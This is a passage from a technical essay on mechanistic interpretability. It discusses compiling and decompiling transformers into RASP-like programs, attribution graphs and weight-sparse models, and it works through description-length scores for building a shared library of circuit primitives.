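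*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) presents RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP with a "standard library" of functions that programmers can combine to solve harder tasks. People wrote this library, but it is roughly what library learning would have to produce from circuits.

### Tracr compiles RASP into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles RASP programs into working transformers. At each position, one example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then averages these marks over the current and earlier positions.

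Tracr first turns this program into a graph with one node per operation and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates the operations one at a time, turning the marking step into an MLP block and the averaging step into an attention head. Next it assigns these components to layers so that each operation comes after its inputs, and gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. Finally it writes out the weights. The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction.

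Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress compiled networks into fewer dimensions, the networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers use.

Compiled networks would still make a good first test of the circuit proposal. Someone could write a dozen programs that share a few functions, compile them into networks, and check whether circuit discovery followed by library learning recovers those functions. A method that failed this test would be unlikely to work on other networks, though passing it would prove little about trained ones.

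### Decompiling a trained transformer

Huang and colleagues go in the opposite direction, from the weights of an ordinarily trained transformer to a program. They write the program in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), which is closer to what transformers really compute. Its two starting variables are `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which token is there, and `pos` marks the position in the same way. Instead of testing a condition, `select` uses a matrix $A$ to score how strongly position $i$ should read from position $s$:

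$$\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s).$$

Here $v_q$ is the variable that supplies the query and $v_k$ the one that supplies the key. `aggregate` turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average of some variable $w$ over the positions so far:

$$v(i) = \sum_{s \le i} \frac{e^{\alpha(i,s)}}{\sum_{s' \le i} e^{\alpha(i,s')}}\; w(s).$$

If $A$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score is high only where the key and query are the same. In D-RASP, this is `k==q`. Shifting the diagonal by one place gives `k==q-1`, which selects the previous position. The last operation, `project`, uses another matrix to turn a variable into scores for the next token.

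Huang and colleagues' translation depends on the assumption that a constant can replace the divisor in GPT-2's layer normalisation with almost no effect on the output. Before each attention layer and MLP block, GPT-2 divides the residual vector by its own standard deviation. This mixes everything in the vector together, because the divisor depends on all of it. To support the assumption, they cite earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned language models to do without the varying divisor and lost little performance.

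With a constant divisor, the residual stream stays a sum of separate terms that the translation can follow through the network. At the input there are two terms, $E\,\text{token}$ and $P\,\text{pos}$, where $E$ and $P$ are the network's embedding matrices. A head in the first layer computes its attention score from both:

$$\big(E\,\text{token}_i + P\,\text{pos}_i\big)^\top Q^\top K \big(E\,\text{token}_s + P\,\text{pos}_s\big).$$

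Multiplying this out gives four products, and each becomes its own `select` line. The token-token product has the matrix $E^\top Q^\top K E$, with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. A person can read from it how strongly a 7 attends to an 8, whereas the raw weights $Q$ and $K$ refer to dimensions that mean nothing on their own. The head's output then gives two new variables, one for the tokens it averaged and one for the positions. If the assumption about layer normalisation holds exactly, repeating this layer by layer yields a program that computes the same function as the network.

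The program's length is a problem. In a network with four heads per layer, every variable continues unchanged and also passes through each head, which makes five versions. Each version can also pass through the MLP block, so every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the input to 20, 200, 2,000 and then 20,000 after the fourth layer. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables it could compare. A one-layer network of this kind becomes a program of 56 lines, while a four-layer network becomes one of 16,201,616 lines, of which 16 million are `select` lines for the last layer.

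### Pruning the program and naming its parts

Huang and colleagues prune in stages, without ever writing out the full program. They first prune connections between whole components, then expand what remains into separate paths and prune those, and finally prune the individual products of queries and keys. At each stage, every connection has a trainable gate, and training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output close to the original network's. They replace each deleted input with a constant that must be the same at every position, so the pruned program can't store separate values for each position in a prompt.

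They measure faithfulness by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program gives the same answers as the network at every scored position. They call decompilation successful if match accuracy reaches 90%, and keep the shortest program that reaches that threshold.

The remaining matrices and functions are still learned numbers, so the last step tries to replace them with entries from a hand-written list. For matrices, the list includes "same token", "previous position", "every third position" and "read from everywhere equally". For functions, it includes leaving the input unchanged and keeping only its largest value. To make the functions easier to match, the method first tries to split each MLP block into functions of a single variable. This worked for 88% of the MLP operations in the final programs. The method accepts a replacement only if match accuracy stays above a threshold.

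### The copying program

One of the networks has two layers with one head each. Huang and colleagues trained it to copy a list in which no number occurs twice. Without its special settings for the markers at the start, middle and end of the sequence, the extracted program is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
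logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has written 14 and 23 so far. The first two lines store the previous token at each position, so the position of the 6 stores 23. The third line finds the position whose stored token matches the current token, 23, which is the position of the 6. The fourth line copies the 6, and the fifth makes it the prediction. The bias in the last line produces the end marker when no other token has a high score.

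This is an induction head, and the pipeline found it without anyone specifying the two heads involved. The mechanism was already in the learned matrices and did not come from the list of primitives, even though the list contained the two matches that an induction head needs. The matrices show the same diagonals when Huang and colleagues only round them and skip the replacement step. The list made the mechanism easier to read. The final program matches the network on 94% of inputs.

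### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues were testing the conjecture that a transformer will handle inputs longer than those in training (length generalisation) if a short RASP program can solve the task. They trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. On each of eight algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting and finding the most frequent letter, at least one network generalised, and they could decompile it. On copying with repeated tokens, binary addition and deciding whether the number of ones is even, no network generalised and decompilation failed.

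They also trained networks on 17 formal languages, where the task is to list which symbols may come next. Fourteen networks generalised, and decompilation worked for nine of them. It failed for the three that didn't generalise.

Pruning made the successful programs much shorter. For finding the most frequent letter, the 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line program both shrank to the same three lines. These lines average the tokens to get the frequency of each letter, use the frequencies as scores, and predict the letter with the highest score.

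Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to decompile networks that don't generalise to the networks themselves, which probably rely on messier rules of thumb. That is plausible, but a failure can also come from the method. The five networks that generalised but couldn't be decompiled all needed their layer normalisation intact. One of them had learned brackets nested up to three deep. The networks for depths of two, four and twelve could all be decompiled, so there is surely a short program for depth three as well. The link between generalisation and decompilation is also weaker when the random seed varies. On one task, two of ten networks could be decompiled although none generalised.

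Decompiling was difficult partly because the program also had to match the network's mistakes on long inputs. Six networks were almost perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones. When Huang and colleagues required a match only on short inputs, they could decompile three of the six.

The experiment with random seeds gives the best evidence that programs are a better starting point for library learning than graphs. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their seed, then counted the different graphs and programs that resulted.

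| Task | Networks decompiled | Different graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| More zeros or ones | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three such votes, interleaved | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Writing a circuit as a program instead of a graph leaves out where each computation happens, so circuits that perform the same computations with different heads get the same description. This reduced the number of distinct descriptions in four of the eight tasks, and only one program was left on the two simplest tasks.

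### What library learning could read in these programs

These are the first programs extracted from ordinarily trained transformers that Stitch could plausibly take as input. The same two lines fetch the previous token in the copying program above and in both programs for copying without repeated pairs, so Stitch would have some exact repeats to find.

The hand-written list replaced only 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLP operations. The rest are still learned matrices and functions, which Huang and colleagues show as heatmaps and explain in English. In the sorting task, a matrix over the 150 numbers has 22,500 entries. Stitch could treat the matrix as a single symbol, which would match nothing else, or as a table of numbers, which would make up most of the program's description length.

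Some of these unreplaced parts closely resemble operations on the list. The program for copying in reverse has a matrix that favours the previous position, but the pipeline didn't replace it, possibly because the network treats the special markers in a way that no entry on the list captures. Exact matching would treat this as a different operation from the one in the copying program, though a person would call them the same. The pipeline also didn't replace the elementwise step in the sorting program, which keeps roughly the largest value, even though keeping the largest value is on the list.

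Replacement can also make a program less faithful. The average match accuracy stayed at 95%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 80% for one program for the interleaved votes and from 94% to 86% for one for counting. The 90% threshold is lenient, since a program can be wrong about one input in ten and still meet it.

All these networks are GPT-2-style models with at most four layers, each trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program because its training data is so varied. They hope language models contain small programs for particular tasks, and cite induction heads as a reason to think so, but they haven't tested this.

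### Attribution graphs with labels

Attribution graphs are the most plentiful source of circuits for language models. To make one, researchers replace the model's MLP blocks with transcoders, which are networks trained to give the same output using only a few active features at a time. They then run a single prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that even a short factual prompt usually gives a graph of 600 to 5,000 features. Researchers therefore group features with similar meanings into supernodes, a step that can take an hour or two per graph.

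*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to sort features into groups. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it makes more or less likely. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the others to groups in batches, and merges groups that mean the same thing. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features. On 100 prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the pipeline found a group for the unstated middle step, here Texas, in 97 cases. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, so the groups reflect something the model being analyzed uses.

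But a label such as "Texas" names a value, and library learning looks for functions. If somebody wrote the graph as `capital_of(state_of(Dallas))`, anti-unification would quickly find the function that all the prompts about states share. The graph itself has weighted links from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A graph for Oakland would link Oakland to California and California to Sacramento, but neither graph records that the link from Dallas to Texas is the same operation as the link from Oakland to California. The pipeline also ignores each feature's layer and position and the flow between features. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the structure that researchers already knew about.

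Birardi and Paulo come closer to assigning types to features. They test each feature on four or five extra prompts about the same concepts and use fixed rules to give it one of four roles. A feature may detect one particular word, detect a family of related words, respond diffusely to a relation, or promote a word as the next output. On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature is active on "is" and looks like a detector for that word. On the extra prompts it is also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules classify it as promoting "capital".

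They tested the groups by suppressing those for one entity and amplifying those for another. When they chose the best combination of groups for each of 2,450 pairs of US states, this switched the answer to the intended capital 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for equally influential features chosen without regard to meaning. With painters and their paintings, the method worked on only 18.9% of pairs. These roles could prevent a library from merging a feature that recognises "Austin" with one that outputs it, but they don't describe the computation between the two.

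Attribution graphs also have a more basic gap, which is that they are calculated with attention patterns held fixed. A graph can therefore show that information moved from one position to another, but not why the attention head read from that position. In RASP terms, the graph leaves out `select`. In the copying program, all the matching that makes it an induction head happens in its two `select` lines.

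### What typed circuit files add

Seth and colleagues call CircuitKIT's files typed, but the types describe the fields of the file and not the inputs and outputs of the components. The toolkit's tests may be more useful to this project than its format. For one of them, let $y_{\text{circuit}}$ be the model's preference for the right answer with only the circuit intact, and let $y_{\text{clean}}$ and $y_{\text{corrupt}}$ be the full model's preference on the original and the contrasting prompt. The score is

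$$F = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

which is 1 if the circuit fully accounts for the behaviour and 0 if it does no better than the contrasting prompt. Another test repeats the search on new samples of the same task and measures how much the circuits overlap. Anyone building a set of circuits for compression could use these to keep out unfaithful and unstable ones. They can't check a rewritten program, however, because they work by switching components on and off.

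### Training networks that are easier to translate

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried making the network simpler before looking for circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

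They wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens and, for each task, pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still does it well. In these circuits, a node is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. At the same accuracy, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model that predicts code equally well.

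The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP block detects the opening quote and classifies it as single or double. An attention head uses the detection to locate the quote and copies its type to the end of the string. In RASP, this is one `select` and one `aggregate`, and the translation would take a few minutes.

The circuit for closing nested lists resembles the example that Lindner and colleagues compiled with Tracr. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted for brackets nested up to four deep also computes an average and applies a threshold. The same two steps appear in a model of Python code and in a tiny network trained only on brackets, although nobody has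 run a library learner on the pair.

Because Gao and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could predict that it would fail on long lists, which dilute the average. The full model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A shared set of primitives should also make predictions like this possible.

The third circuit they interpreted tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the name `current` onto the token that gives its value, such as `set()`. When the name comes up again, a later head matches it against the stored copy and retrieves the value. The copying program works almost the same way, but its first head always reads from the previous position, while the first head in this circuit reads from recent tokens more generally. A useful library should probably treat the two as versions of one operation,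 but for Stitch to do this, someone would first have to write that difference as an argument.

Gao and colleagues have released the pruned circuits for all the sparse models in their experiments. This gives library learning a set of circuits in the same small units with every connection listed, which it doesn't have for ordinary language models. The operations in the circuits still need names. Interpreting each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues chose those three because they looked simple. Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they are active, so translating them into yes-or-no conditions would lose part of what they do.

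Later work suggests that software could do more of the naming. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. However, one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so an explanation that holds in one circuit may not hold in another.

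The larger obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. To study existing models, they train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models store some of the same information in corresponding places. To explain the ordinary model, a program extracted from the sparse one would also have to describe the ordinary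 model's steps, and changing a single signal doesn't test that.

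## What a compression score rewards, worked on four small circuits

Once circuits exist as programs, a library learner needs a score for choosing between libraries. The sum introduced at the start, the length of the library plus the lengths of the rewritten circuits, assumes that every program is exactly right. Programs extracted from networks rarely are, so the score needs a third part:

$$S = |L| + \sum_i |R_i| + \sum_i E_i.$$

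Here $E_i$ is the length of the corrections needed to turn program $i$'s answers into the network's answers on a set of test inputs. The best library is the one with the lowest $S$.

This is a two-part code, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978 together with the term "minimum description length", according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019). The first part describes a hypothesis, and the second describes the data using that hypothesis. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a table of heights and the times objects take to fall from them. One can write down the coefficients of Newton's law, the heights, and the small differences between the predicted and measured times, instead of listing every time in full. A more complicated formula would shrink the differences further, but beyond some point the formula takes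 more bits to write down than it saves.

For circuits, the library and the programs are the hypothesis, and the network's behaviour is the data. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) scores an explanation of a network in the same two parts. It calls the score for the hypothesis complexity and uses the score for the data to measure faithfulness.

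### Four circuits in a small language

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. It uses a simplified variant of RASP. `sel` takes a key, a query and a test, in that order, and works like RASP's `select` except that it reads only earlier positions. `agg` works like `aggregate`. The variables are `token` and `pos`. The tests are `eq`, which checks that the key equals the query, and `prev`, which checks that the key is exactly one less than the query. `uniform` selects every earlier position.

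```
induction           agg (sel (agg (sel pos pos prev) token) token eq) token
duplicate finding   agg (sel token token eq) pos
backward copying    agg (sel token token eq) (agg (sel pos pos prev) token)
histogram           agg uniform token
```

The first program is the induction circuit described earlier. Duplicate finding looks for an earlier copy of the current token and returns its position. Backward copying also looks for an earlier copy, but returns the token just before it, which is the next one needed when writing a list in reverse. The histogram gives the frequency of each token so far.

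Length here means the number of symbols, not counting brackets. Stitch measures length in nearly the same way. In their experiments, Bowers and colleagues gave each symbol a weight of 100 and each argument passed to a function a weight of 1. The four programs have 11, 6, 11 and 3 symbols, or 31 in total.

Two pieces of code repeat, and either can become a library function:

```
previous     =  agg (sel pos pos prev) token
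match k v    =  agg (sel k token eq) v
```

`previous` fetches the token one place back. `match` finds where `k` equals the current token and fetches `v` from there. Each definition takes 6 symbols.

| | Base language | With `previous` | With `previous` and `match` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Duplicate finding | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Backward copying | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Histogram | 3 | 3 | 3 |
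| Library | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 31 | 27 | 24 |

With both functions, induction becomes `match previous token` and backward copying becomes `match token previous`. These are the same operation with its arguments swapped, which is hard to see in the original code and harder in two diagrams of attention heads. The circuit proposal is meant to reveal this kind of relationship, and here minimizing the total length was enough to find it.

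### Which functions earn a name

Suppose a function's definition has $b$ symbols, of which $p$ are parameters that each appear once. Every call replaces the $b - p$ fixed symbols with a single name, so $n$ calls save

$$n\,(b - p - 1) - b$$

symbols after paying for the definition. Bowers and colleagues use a slightly fuller version, which adds a bonus when a parameter appears several times in the definition, because the caller writes that argument only once. Either way, the score rewards roughly the size of the shared code multiplied by the number of places it occurs.

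`previous` has no parameters and two uses, so it saves $2 \times 5 - 6 = 4$ symbols. `match` has two parameters and three uses, so it saves $3 \times 3 - 6 = 3$. If nobody had studied duplicate finding, `match` would have only two uses and save nothing. The remaining three circuits would total 21 symbols with or without it, so adding it to the library would not improve the compression score. General operations need more examples than specific ones before they reduce the symbol count.

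Induction doesn't get a name. Once the library contains `previous` and `match`, induction is three symbols long, so naming it saves $2n - 3$ symbols over $n$ uses. That adds a symbol if induction is used once and saves one if it is used twice. Because the vocabulary depends on which behaviours people chose to study, the best-known mechanism in the field would be missing from this library until somebody added another circuit that uses induction as a step, as the indirect-object circuit seems to.

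### How to count near-duplicates

The second use could also come from the same circuit in another model. With induction circuits from ten models, naming induction would save 17 symbols, more than `previous` and `match` save together in the original example. But the nine extra copies of the circuit add no new information about what circuits are made of.

Near-duplicates like these already occur among decompiled programs. Huang and colleagues extracted equivalent programs from a one-layer and a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent letter. If a library learner counted every network as a separate entry, its library would mostly reflect which tasks had the most training runs.

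To avoid a similar problem, DreamCoder discards functions that are useful only in programs for a single task, and Bowers and colleagues added the same rule to Stitch. For circuits, a reasonable version would give all descriptions of one behaviour a combined weight of one. Ten induction circuits would then count a tenth each, naming induction would lose a symbol as before, and real differences between the ten would still have some influence. The number of models in which a mechanism appears is also worth recording, but separately, because it is evidence that networks tend to learn the mechanism, whereas a library is supposed to show what different mechanisms have in common.

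Deciding what counts as one behaviour takes some judgement. Huang and colleagues list "more zeros or ones" and "most frequent letter" as separate tasks but describe their programs as essentially equivalent, so grouping by task name would count the histogram twice.

Grouping can also put different mechanisms together. One of their networks copies lists in which tokens may repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens may not, so it has to match on two tokens at once. Early in training, it matched each of the two tokens separately and added the results. By the end, an MLP block combined the current token and the two before it into one variable, with an entry for every possible triple, and the network matched on that. Both mechanisms do the same task. A library learner that kept only one description per behaviour would probably keep the early mechanism, whose parts resemble those of other circuits,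 and lose the one the finished network uses. Giving each description a weight of one half would at least keep both.

### How the base language decides the result

If the small language had included `previous` from the start, as a variable like `token`, the four circuits would take 21 symbols, and adding `match` would bring them to 18. The learner would never find `previous`, because a single symbol can't get shorter. Someone reading the library might conclude that match-and-fetch is the basic operation of these circuits, even though `previous`, the other half of the answer, was already in the language.

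This affects real programs too. D-RASP's hand-written list already contains the test for the previous position, so a library learner working on these programs could discover what people build from that test but not the test itself.

The choice of base language can also change the boundaries between operations. If ordinary subtraction replaces the `prev` test, fetching the previous token becomes `agg (sel pos (minus pos 1) eq) token`. This has 8 symbols and closely resembles `match`, but compares positions instead of tokens. A single function, `lookup k q v = agg (sel k q eq) v`, would cover both. Defining `previous` through `lookup` and using both functions throughout takes 27 symbols in total, while defining `previous` and `match` separately takes 26. Two separate operations therefore score better than two cases of one operation, but a one-symbol difference is too small to support conclusions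 about transformers.

A symbol count also treats every symbol as equally simple. In a trained network, `eq` and `prev` stand for matrices of learned numbers. Gauderis and colleagues therefore charge for the contents of each component as well as for the wiring between them:

$$L(D) + \sum_{f} L(f),$$

where $D$ is the wiring diagram and $f$ runs over the different components. Without the second term, the shortest description of any network would be a single box labelled "the network". Splitting the box into simpler parts reduces the second term and increases the first, and the best level of detail is where further splitting stops paying.

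They add a penalty for how hard the components are for a person to understand. A description can become shorter by using stranger parts, and they count this as an improvement only if the length saved is at least as large as the added difficulty. Nobody has a good way to measure that difficulty, so they choose a code that gives short descriptions to the forms people expect to find interpretable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks descriptions in the same order as people would by ease of understanding, shorter descriptions are guaranteed to be better explanations. Most of the argument depends on that condition, and the choice of code is another way for the designer's expectations to affect the result.

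### The invariance theorem

A well-known theorem seems to make the choice of language harmless. Let $K_A(x)$ be the length of the shortest program in language $A$ that prints the data $x$ and then stops. For any two general-purpose programming languages $A$ and $B$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently proved this in the 1960s. The proof uses an interpreter for $B$ written in $A$. Putting the interpreter before any program in $B$ gives a program that runs in $A$, so the shortest program in $A$ is longer than the shortest in $B$ by at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the data. The same argument works in the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter.

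An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters when the data run to billions of bits, but it can matter more than anything else when there is little data. Grünwald warns that the theorem is then not very informative, and that the chosen hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax. For the four circuits, translating from the language with a built-in `previous` to the one without it takes only the definition, so the constant is 6 symbols, but the entire library saves only 7. Translating between two realistic languages would take far more than 6 symbols, and the hand-made part of the circuit catalogue contains only dozens of entries.

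Even a very large catalogue wouldn't completely solve the problem. The theorem limits only the difference in total length, so two libraries of similar length can still divide up the work very differently. It also applies only to general-purpose languages, and RASP is deliberately not one. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every set of data in a general-purpose language, so practical methods have to use restricted languages and will miss any regularities those languages can't express.

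Ellis and colleagues describe the starting language as a prior, an advance assumption about which programs are likely. In that sense no base language for circuits is neutral, but researchers can check how much a result depends on the language by running the same catalogue through several base languages written by different people. They could then put more trust in the functions that appear each time. In the example, `match` is in the best library for all three languages, though only narrowly in the third. `previous` is in the best library for two of them and built into the other.

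### What errors cost

To compare program length with errors, both need to be in bits. The small language has seven symbols, so each takes $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits, and the 7 symbols saved by the library are worth about 20 bits. This overstates the saving, because the library adds two names to the language, which raises every symbol to $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits. The saving then falls to about 11 bits, before counting the parameters `k` and `v`.

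Now suppose the `previous` step in one circuit isn't quite the same as in the other, and using a single primitive for both gives the wrong answer on 1% of 1,000 test inputs. Marking every input as right or wrong, with a code designed for a 1% error rate, takes

$$1000\left(0.01\log_2\frac{1}{0.01} + 0.99\log_2\frac{1}{0.99}\right) \approx 81 \text{ bits}.$$

If the number of errors is already known, listing all possible sets of ten inputs and giving the position of the right one takes slightly fewer bits. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses this method to encode the choice of $d$ items out of $m$, which takes $\log_2 \binom{m}{d}$ bits, or 78 here. Both figures cover only which inputs are wrong. Giving the network's actual answers would take up to 16 more bits per answer with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

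The merger therefore adds about four times as many bits as the whole library saves. A saving of 20 bits would offset marking two errors in 1,000 inputs, which takes 19 bits, but not three, which takes 27.

Heads that do almost the same thing are a problem. One of the reverse-copying programs that Huang and colleagues extracted uses four selectors together where `previous` uses a single `sel`. They fetch the preceding token up to the marker that separates the input list from the output, and after it they fetch only the marker. The network needs this exception because the second half reverses the token order, so the neighbour stored there would be the wrong one. The small language avoids the exception by letting `sel` read only earlier positions and ignoring the problem of several matches. Replacing the four selectors with `previous` would make the program look much tidier, but the correction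 term should stop a library learner from doing so if the answers change.

But the size of the correction term depends on the number of test inputs. With 100 inputs instead of 1,000, correcting the same 1% error rate takes about 8 bits, and the merger shortens the total description. This dependence makes sense in ordinary statistics, because more data can justify a more detailed hypothesis, but researchers can generate as many inputs as they like for a network. With enough inputs, even a tiny difference between two heads will justify two separate primitives, and eventually the circuits will share no primitives.

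### Setting a threshold instead

Gauderis and colleagues prefer to set a minimum level of faithfulness and then look for the simplest explanation that reaches it. They argue that a trained network's weights are fully known, so, unlike with noisy experimental data, the search doesn't need to decide how much of the behaviour to treat as noise. They also require the explanation to contain enough detail to reconstruct what each component does to within a set tolerance, which would catch a program that gets the right output by the wrong steps. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, similarly ranks the smaller of two equally faithful circuits higher.

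When the threshold is an error rate, the number of test inputs no longer changes the balance between length and accuracy, but errors within the limit carry no penalty. At the 90% threshold that Huang and colleagues used, a program can get 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong. Identifying those inputs would take about 469 bits, more than five times the length of all four circuits in the base language. A search that rewards only shortness will use as much of this allowance as it can, probably by dropping rare special cases.

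Both approaches also need a sound measure of error. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size from the same discovery method, and finds pairs in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score performs worse on new inputs. In one group of these misranked pairs, choosing by faithfulness reduced performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. The evaluation replaced the removed components' activations with zeros. Other replacements changed both how often pairs were misranked and how much performance was lost. A threshold on such a score can accept the worse of two circuits and reject the better one.

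For a library of circuits, a threshold still seems the better choice, provided that researchers apply it to the individual steps, test on inputs that weren't used to find the circuits, and try several levels. Huang and colleagues already try several levels for single networks, plotting program length against match accuracy. The same plot for a whole library would show the accuracy at which a shared `previous` has to split into two functions. If it splits at 91%, it was probably never one operation, but if it holds until 99.9%, the remaining difference may be small enough to record as an exception.

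## Compressing activations and weights instead of finished circuits

A library learned from the catalogue of circuits is limited to the behaviours the catalogue covers, most of which people chose by hand. In a rival approach, researchers run a network on ordinary data, without picking a task first, and look for the shortest description of its activations or of the weights it uses.

### Choosing an autoencoder by its description length

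Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, started with sparse autoencoders. Training normally pushes an autoencoder to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features. They proposed counting bits instead. Suppose someone wants to send a network's activations to a friend. The sender first transmits the decoder, which lists the direction of every feature. Then, for each token, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly. This is a two-part code, like the score for a circuit library. The decoder goes out only once, so over a large dataset its cost per token shrinks to almost nothing. If $L_0$ of the $D$ features are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, the rest of the message takes at most about

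$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits per token. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active features, but each one takes more bits to identify. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three ways of encoding GPT-2's activations, with 7 bits for each strength.

| Code | Active features | Size of dictionary | Published bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | None needed | 5,376 |
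| One feature for every possible 128-token text | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 13,993 |

The last figure appears to be a mistake. Identifying one feature in that dictionary takes 1,999 bits, and the formula adds 7 to give 2,006, but the published number is 7 times 1,999. With 2,006 bits, the absurd third code is shorter than the raw activations, though the autoencoder's code is still the shortest. The main reason to reject the third code is that its decoder would need an entry for every possible text, and the formula doesn't count the decoder. The comparison also slightly favors the autoencoder, because it explains only 93% of the variance in the activations while the other two codes lose nothing.

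The experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, is more persuasive. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of many widths and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. Narrow autoencoders learned dots and small fragments, while very wide ones learned features that looked like whole digits from the training set. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned pen strokes, which several digits can share. Stitch also found parts of intermediate size in technical drawings, and in both cases minimizing the bit count produced parts of a useful size.

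### Why sparsity alone splits features

When researchers enlarge an autoencoder's dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. This is called feature splitting, and it can produce dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues explain it with an example of two properties, A and B. An autoencoder can learn one feature for each property and activate both when A and B occur together, or it can learn three features, for "only A", "only B" and "both". The second option is sparser because it never needs more than one active feature.

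Adding a feature for a combination doesn't always shorten the description. Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently. Using three features (A alone, B alone, and both together) instead of two reduces the average number active from 0.20 to 0.19, but increases the length of the most efficient code from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. If A and B instead occur together on 8% of tokens, the three features take only 0.685 bits, so the combination is worth its own feature. The same trade-off determines which functions are worth naming in a library.

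Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length only to choose among autoencoders they had already trained, and training several autoencoders takes a lot of compute for large models. A more serious limitation for finding primitives is that a short code for activations describes only what the network has computed at a given point, not the operations that computed it, which are in the weights.

### Splitting the weights

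Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore decompose the weights. Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of vectors. They hope each of these parts is one mechanism. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons spread across several layers. One part could hold all the weights involved, and removing it should not change the network's output on inputs unrelated to the sky.

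Three training losses are together meant to minimise the length of the description of the mechanisms used on each input. The faithfulness loss makes the parts add up to the original weights, which is stricter than the usual requirement that a circuit reproduce the network's behaviour. The minimality loss makes the few parts that matter most on an input reproduce the output by themselves. The simplicity loss penalises parts that span many layers or have high rank, meaning they work with many independent directions at once.

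Braun and colleagues tested this method on three toy networks with known mechanisms. One stores more features than it has dimensions, one computes more functions than it has neurons, and one spreads its functions over several layers. The method recovered the right mechanisms in all three, with small errors. But each part was as large as the whole network, and the method worked only within a narrow range of settings and needed a good guess at how many parts an input needs.

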